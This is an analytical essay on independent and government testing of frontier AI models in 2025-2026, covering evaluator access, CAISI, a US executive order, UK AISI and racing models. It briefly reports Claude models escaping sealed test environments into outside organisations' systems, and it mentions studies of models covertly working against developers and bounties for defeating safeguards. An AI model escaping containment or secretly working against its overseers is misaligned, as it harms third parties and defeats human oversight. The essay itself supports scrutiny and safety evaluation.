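Developers have partly made up for the short tests by inviting outsiders to attack their models after launch. OpenAI ran a two-month bug bounty for GPT-5.5 from 23 April 2026, offering $25,000 for the first prompt to defeat the model's safeguards on all five biological test questions. Anthropic runs a private programme that pays up to $35,000 for a similar find. Both programmes give outsiders far longer than three weeks, but they cover safeguards on a product already in use, and participants sign non-disclosure agreements. xAI's bounty excludes model behaviour.

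Competitors can also test each other. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards turned off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI published its own in parallel. A rival has expertise and equipment that a small non-profit may lack, and little reason to be lenient. But these models were already on the market, so the exercise could not affect their release.

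### Who checks the developer's own tests?

Developers have months and large teams for their own evaluations, so an outsider can learn a lot by checking that work instead of repeating a small part of it. The Future of Life Institute looked at nine companies and found none where independent experts had verified the dangerous-capability tests for the company's flagship model and judged whether it had interpreted the results soundly.

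That finding is accurate for the flagships it covers, but Anthropic had already arranged something similar for its risk reports, which aren't tied to each model release. For a 2025 review of a pilot report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons for them. That assessment is especially helpful to readers, who normally have to take a company's word that the missing passages are harmless.

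METR went further with the February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit, has since begun reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

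OpenAI did one such review in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI showed several of them its methods and results over multiple weeks. It changed the experiment on their advice and explained why it rejected some recommendations, so readers can see what the outsiders changed, which is rare in a system card.

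### When the tests themselves cause harm

Testing a model's hacking skills can endanger people uninvolved in the test. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed off and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is investigating. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations that summer and later resumed them.

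A halt like this reduces outside testing while it lasts, but competition isn't the cause, and continuing with leaky tests would have been worse. It matters more whether developers also delay releases. If a developer stops outside hacking tests but keeps to its launch schedule, customers get a model that has had less scrutiny than usual.

### Evaluators inside the company

The incidents of 2026 also strengthened the case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A tester who sees only the model can't check this.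 Apollo sells this kind of expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing is sound.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and follow a model's training and internal use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published seven principles for assessors within days of Amodei's and Altman's pledges of "employee-like access" in September 2026. One principle gives companies time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own rules.

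The main dispute was over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

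The companies have some reason to fear leaks. Evaluators who work at several developers could carry secrets between them, and METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. However, the same facts are often both commercial secrets and evidence of danger. Details of how a company rewarded its model in training, for instance, may interest competitors and also explain why the model cheats.

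Anthropic reached terms with METR first. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reported that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

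Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and in the lowest, where SecureBio starts, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator is Faculty, which it will pay for the work. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and this arrangement doesn't meet that standard.

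In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Embedded evaluators need employees who will talk to them, and Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

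On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Team or length | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
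| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed models and periods; approved staff only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models; no published results on internal-only ones |
| METR at OpenAI | Not given | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
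| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not given | Models' inner workings during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The agreements give outsiders material they rarely had before. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will be able to study how training rewarded a model, which no test of the finished product can reveal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

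But this is less access than employees have. Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. It can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These restrictions make it harder to find problems OpenAI doesn't already know about, because evaluators must know whom to ask and what to ask for.

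OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and their planned work, but concludes that OpenAI has fallen short of that promise. He thinks it has plausibly met the weaker commitment to outside evaluators in the White House accord. He also regards Goodfire's role as close to contract work, which seems right, since the results go mainly to the client.

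Transluce, a non-profit that takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, is the most explicit about the limits on its access. It states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Neither Transluce nor Apollo will complete its pilot before 2027.

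Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish its results on such models. Its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an unreleased model, the committee will hear of it in time to act, but the public will hear of it only if OpenAI discloses it.

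## Do governments still test models before release?

Governments still test new models before release, and more developers give them access than in 2024. By May 2026 five companies had agreed to testing by CAISI, up from two in August 2024. But the governments' side of the arrangement has become less reliable. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI also has no permanent director and far less money than its British counterpart, UK AISI. In September UK AISI did not get access to one leading model, and the White House asked developers to let American agencies test new models first, a request it dropped in October.

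### What developers have handed over

Governments' early access to models was patchy at first. By the Seoul summit of May 2024, three of the four developers thought to have promised it at Bletchley had reportedly not yet given it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement letting the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the public could use them. They published their findings on both. Testing now worked much as Rishi Sunak had described it at Bletchley.

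Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025. Critics, including British parliamentarians who signed an open letter that August, complained that UK AISI had received the model only after the public did. Google answered that outside testers, including UK AISI, check its models and had done so for Gemini 2.5, but it didn't give a date. If UK AISI began work in April, Google gave a government access to the model, but not before deployment. Google could still argue that it broke no written promise, because under the Seoul text, companies were asked only to consider evaluations by their home governments. Google's home government is that of the United States, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

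In May 2026 CAISI extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's priorities and the administration's AI Action Plan. Neither the 2024 agreements nor the new ones included Meta.

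CAISI's terms are more generous than those ARC had for GPT-4. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. A private tester would struggle to match this, because the people who know enough to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is right mostly work for governments.

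NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, which is a lot for a small office in under two years. Some were of models that developers had still not released. The agreements also cover assessments after deployment, so the total can't be read as a count of tests before release. NIST didn't say in the announcement how many evaluations fell into each group, which models they covered or what the testers found.

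The details of the announcement soon disappeared from the department's website, according to *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, a June Reuters report by Rozen, Acharya and Shakil. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times that month, reports that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order on the same subject. Neither account suggests that the companies withdrew.

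### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by criticizing "overly burdensome regulation". The order creates a voluntary scheme that covers one danger, a model's ability to hack.

1. Three agencies design a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, an analysis by an American law firm, says that they had 60 days to do it.
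2. The agencies set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached it.
3. A developer that has joined the scheme gives the government access to its covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences before other customers get it.

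Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer, finishes a model on 1 March, and the NSA finds that it is a covered model. If the government uses its full 30 days, a bank or hospital among the trusted partners can start using the model on 31 March to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. Some of those weaknesses are then fixed before criminals can get the same model.

The 30-day limit in the signed order was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with a draft that the administration rejected in May. The draft allowed up to 90 days, which would have been hard to fit with the pace of releases, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14. Thirty days is longer than the two to three weeks that OpenAI and Google report as their maximum for outside evaluators, but it is only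 an upper limit, so a developer could give the government three days and still be within it.

The order gives officials no power over a developer that declines to take part. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, another law firm's analysis, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. The order is also narrower than CAISI's agreements. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking would not be covered, so the government's early access to it would still depend on CAISI.

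The secrecy of the scheme has drawn criticism. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, nobody outside the agencies could notice. The proposal recommends having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the work. These centres take no money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and staff who work with the agencies. However, an extra check would take time, and the government has at most 30 days with each model.

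The agencies have the same good reasons as developers to keep dangerous test questions secret. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, because publishing them would reveal nothing about the model. The order sets no criteria for that choice, as the Federation of American Scientists also complains. The choice matters because a bank that gets a powerful hacking model weeks before its competitors has a real advantage.

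The agencies finished the voluntary testing framework on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that it was complete, citing a White House official. The White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others that day to discuss it. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) found no plan to make the details public, and CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

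The companies' 2023 commitments were vague, but they were public, so Wang and colleagues could compare them with what the companies later did. Outsiders can't do the same for the August framework because they don't know which developers have joined, how many days the government gets with a covered model in practice, or what happens after a worrying result.

### Did access become a power to block?

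In June 2026 the American government halted the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. No promise of access had given it the power to do this. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on Fable and its companion model, Mythos, and Fable went offline.

Export controls restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, says the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. That may explain why a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans. A company that serves millions of people over the internet can't easily check each user's nationality, so the quickest way to comply is to switch the model off.

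The fullest account of the decision is *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to the article, the outcome resulted from "a war of influence" among people close to the president, in which CAISI's evaluations mattered little. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

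The government's access to models for testing had not given it the legal power to block them. The Commerce Department relied on its export authority, which doesn't depend on a testing agreement, and could presumably have used it against a model that no official had tested. The new order had disclaimed any preclearance power only days before, and the framework it called for did not yet exist.

In practice the two are harder to separate. Officials who test a model early learn early what it can do, and in June they showed they were willing to act on a concern of this kind. A delay that ends in approval also closely resembles a permit, whatever its legal basis. The Hindustan Times story cites analysts who expected the order to complicate release plans, because national security officials might judge a model risky and delay its release.

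Developers might share less with testers, since a bad result could now stop a launch. Or they might hand models over earlier, because losing a product that customers already use is worse than launching a few weeks late. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 was less disruptive than Anthropic's with Fable, which favours handing models over earlier. Refusing to be tested also gives a developer little protection, because the government could act without its cooperation.

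The government published no findings to justify the suspension, which is the larger problem. If Fable 5 was dangerous enough to take offline, other developers needed to know what to look for in their own models. Otherwise, the suspension was a mistake that harmed Anthropic and its customers. Even a heavily redacted CAISI assessment would have helped outsiders judge whether the suspension was justified.

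### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI is doing this work without stable leadership. Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, dropping "safety" from its name, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new names reflect what different presidents want to emphasise, but Transformer's sources say the testing has continued throughout.

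The changes of director have probably done more harm. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST, to which CAISI belongs, has also served as CAISI's acting director. Developers may reasonably want to know who will run the office next month before they hand over their most valuable unreleased product. Burns's removal also raises a question about fairness, because officials who dislike one of the companies that CAISI tests were apparently able to decide who ran it.

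CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its work grew a great deal over that time. An Associated Press investigation from November 2026, La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI, but it includes a $10 million loan spread over two years, which raises CAISI's funding to about $15 million. Both estimates therefore imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

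Both parties in Congress seem willing to give CAISI more money. In June the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources say he withdrew it because a House rule capped the sum at $20 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a hearing in July that CAISI could use more money, because the people it needs can earn far more in industry.

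Money matters partly because the tests are getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way. Finding it means going through every step the agent took, which takes far more time than marking an answer right or wrong.

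UK AISI's larger budget seems to help it find more vulnerabilities than CAISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is what one would expect if UK AISI has three times as many people looking, but it isn't conclusive. Developers decide what goes in a system card, and CAISI may have reported findings that officials considered too sensitive to publish.

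### Why CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI used to publish assessments of models, including comparisons of their performance. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop while they implemented the new order. The Hindustan Times names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Cairncross and Bessent had pushed for security to play a larger part in testing. Some of their colleagues resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities.

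CAISI's reports did not resume after the agencies finished their classification framework at the start of August. A short pause while the agencies decided what to classify would have been understandable, because a report might have revealed something they later wanted to keep secret. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

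Some of CAISI's work has reached the public through a partner. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI under a February 2025 agreement. The questions concern knowledge that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best got about two-thirds right. The models also tended to answer even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. The researchers expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

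These results are useful, and CAISI chose the subject, but they do not replace the missing reports. Scale, which published them, sells testing services and has worked for Meta as an outside tester. The benchmark also covers one field, whereas readers could learn from a CAISI assessment what the government found when it tested a particular model with its safeguards removed.

The norm of government testing has weakened in the United States, although the tests continue. Private testing has a similar problem, because developers influence what their evaluators may publish. A government tester could have made up for this, since it doesn't depend on the developer for income. At present, knowing that CAISI has tested a model doesn't help a customer judge whether the model's system card is accurate.

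The tests can still help even if the results stay private. CAISI can tell a developer about a weakness in time to fix it, and product improvement is one of the stated purposes of the May agreements. CAISI can also warn other parts of government. Outsiders cannot tell how often it has done either.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises the story. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI, according to a Commerce Department official. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the department.

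The Associated Press followed on 8 November with an account from two former officials, who said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money.

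So far there is evidence that CAISI has a new reporting line, but not that its results have been altered. CAISI was also never strictly independent of the president, who appoints and can dismiss the head of its department. Closeness to a national leader doesn't necessarily compromise a tester, either. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the British prime minister on AI, and Transformer counts such links among the reasons for the institute's influence.

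The British institute still publishes its findings, though, which makes political pressure easier to detect. If CAISI published its findings, a researcher who tested the same model and got very different results could say so. Now that the reports have stopped, someone could soften a finding before it reached the White House without outsiders knowing. An informal arrangement makes this worse because it may leave no record of who asked for what. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, complained to the Associated Press that officials are not explaining decisions of "immense public consequence" to the public.

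Toh and others also question what CAISI is now for. In September, leading developers signed the White House accord, under which they are to hire their own external auditors, and several have invited private evaluators inside. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role this leaves for government testing. CAISI could do work that private firms can't, such as tests that need classified knowledge. It could also check the auditors, but the accord doesn't give it that job.

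### The American request to test first

UK AISI's problem in September 2026 was access, rather than money or skill. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and UK AISI was not among them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

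On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* cites a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from Cairncross's office. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the American official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", because the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing a model with partners.

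The request concerned the order of testing, although some coverage made it sound like a ban on British testing. The focus on order helps to explain how UK AISI could test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. If the policy applied to every new model, American agencies may have finished with Astra in time for the British to test it too. The table compares the request with what is known of the institute's work on leading models in 2026.

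| Model | Released | UK AISI's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | Tested hacking skills and alignment before release |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Tested before release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | System card lists several vulnerabilities it found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | System card lists several vulnerabilities it found |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No access |
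| GPT-6 Astra | September | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not known; Politico reported the American request two days later |

Mythos 5.1 is the only confirmed gap, and the reason for it is uncertain. Mint says Anthropic appears to have followed the White House's request. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. After the export controls in June, the company had good reason to be careful about sending a powerful model abroad, even if nobody had told it not to. In either case the pressure came from government policy, so it would be unfair to count the gap as a developer quietly giving up on outside testing.

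The American argument for going first has some force. If a model can find weaknesses in government networks, it makes sense to repair them before more people, including those working for an ally, have the model. But a long American review can leave other governments little time for their own tests. Suppose a developer allows 30 days for all government testing. If American agencies use 25 of them, UK AISI has five days left to test the model and report its findings to the developer. The developer can then delay the launch or release a model that UK AISI, the better-funded institute, has barely examined. The NSA may well be better at testing a model's hacking abilities, but its expertise would help less with a model that misleads its users.

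On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without falling out with Washington. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, notes that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change in a speech the next day. Asked how durable it was, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident Britain would be able to test the latest models, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

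Since October, UK AISI has been roughly where it was before September. Developers may share unreleased models with it, but no law requires them to, and the White House no longer objects. Narayan did not say whether American agencies still expect to see each model first, or whether the institute would now receive Mythos 5.1. But British officials have now seen how quickly their access can stop. It depends on the consent of each developer and of the American government, which interrupted it by making a request.

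## Does competition explain which norms held and which thinned?

Competition is a good explanation for the decline of slow steps, such as trials with human participants, and for the conditions companies attached to their promises to pause. It doesn't explain the growth of government testing or OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold a new flagship model. Concern for reputation explains several of the same facts about as well, because outsiders notice a missing system card much sooner than a missing trial.

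### The racing argument

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the argument a simple mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

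Two other features of the race affect how much safety the teams choose. One is how much capability matters to the outcome, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the winner, so a team gains little by cutting precautions. The other is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

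Suppose µ is 2, e is 1, and two teams each know how capable the other is. The stronger team has a capability of 1.5 and the weaker one 1.1. If the weaker team drops all its precautions, it scores 1.1. The stronger team has to match that score to stay in front, which limits its safety level to 0.4 and makes the chance of disaster 60%. If the gap were 0.1, the leader's safety level could be only 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90%. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader could take every precaution and still win. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the chance of disaster is 42%.

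The result changes if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. Suppose both start at complete safety. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra one-point risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut, and the chance of disaster is zero. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting. The teams then settle at a safety level of 0.4.

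The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors and more information generally raise the danger in this model. But if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team becomes less likely to win. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. With five teams and no information, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

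The finding about information raises a concern about system cards, which show rivals how capable a model is. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements. System cards also describe a company's precautions, and a rival that sees them may feel less need to cut its own.

The model describes a single race with a single prize, whereas AI companies release one product after another. It also assumes that every precaution reduces a team's lead, which is true of only some safety practices.

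People playing a simplified race for money show some of the same behaviour. In 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had paired participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to the player's own risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices can result from early momentum, an opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. A company may be more tempted than these players were, because much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people. On the other hand, the players had no customers, regulators or worried employees to restrain them.

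### Why companies might still cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, started from the same worry but were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They described a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them invested in safety but each expects to gain by investing less. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and market forces have made safety failures expensive for the drug companies themselves.

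Their test for whether a company should cooperate depends on what it expects of its rival. Let p be the probability that the rival cooperates. The company does better by cooperating if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the payoff when both cooperate, b when the company cooperates alone, c when it alone defects, and d when both defect. Suppose these are worth 3, 0, 4 and 1. Defecting then pays better whatever the rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that fines or angry customers reduce c from 4 to 2.5. The company does better by cooperating if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If cooperating alone also becomes less costly, so that b rises from 0 to 0.5, it needs to be only slightly more than half sure.

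Companies therefore don't need complete trust in one another, and outsiders can help by changing the payoffs. Askell and colleagues add that repeated dealings make cooperation easier, since a company that cheats today can expect retaliation later. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small cut in safety may be enough to take the lead. They also accept that being first may be worth less than people assume, because a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

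*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, a company could be harming its own interests when it cuts safety to keep up, but it could still make those cuts if its managers believed they were in its interest.

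### Which steps should thin first?

In a later model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that follows safety procedures pays an extra cost each round and also moves more slowly. *Racing to the precipice* combines these two effects. The slower pace is probably the more serious of the two for a company that raises tens of billions of dollars, because it can hire more people to write a system card but can't use money to recover three weeks of lost time.

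If competition is what thins safety practices, steps that delay a release should thin before steps that can run alongside it. The table compares this expectation with what is known about the main practices.

| Practice | Does the launch have to wait? | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card on launch day | No, staff can write it during testing | Kept for nearly every major model since spring 2025, with a few late or missing | Yes |
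| Automated tests of dangerous capabilities | Hardly | More tests, reported in more detail | Yes |
| Trials with human participants | Yes, for months, unless they use an older model | Became rare | Yes |
| Outside tests before launch | Partly, since testers can start on an unfinished version | More testers, but short access | Partly |
| Public attacks on safeguards after launch | No | OpenAI and Anthropic pay for successful ones | Yes |
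| Persuasion tests | Not if they are automated | OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 | No |
| Government tests before launch | Partly | Five developers had agreed to them by May 2026, up from two | No |

The expectation fits the evidence fairly well, but it was written after the evidence was known, so the match is weaker support than a successful forecast would be. Some of the entries also have other explanations. Trials with human participants are slow, but they are also expensive and sometimes unnecessary, so their decline can't show which of these reasons mattered.

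Racing can also reduce disclosure even when publishing would take little time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is likely to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. If so, companies would be expected to withhold whatever would help a competitor. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits this prediction. It is long but leaves out basic facts about how the company built the models.

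### How fast are releases now?

Developers release new models much more often than they did in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4o about 14 months after GPT-4, although it updated GPT-4 in between. From the first Claude in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Anthropic averaged about five months between main versions.

The next table counts new versions of each developer's main general-purpose model and leaves out smaller, cheaper ones. Most of the dates come from a table published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) supplies the November dates. The averages for 2026 run from each developer's last release of 2025 to its latest release as of 18 November.

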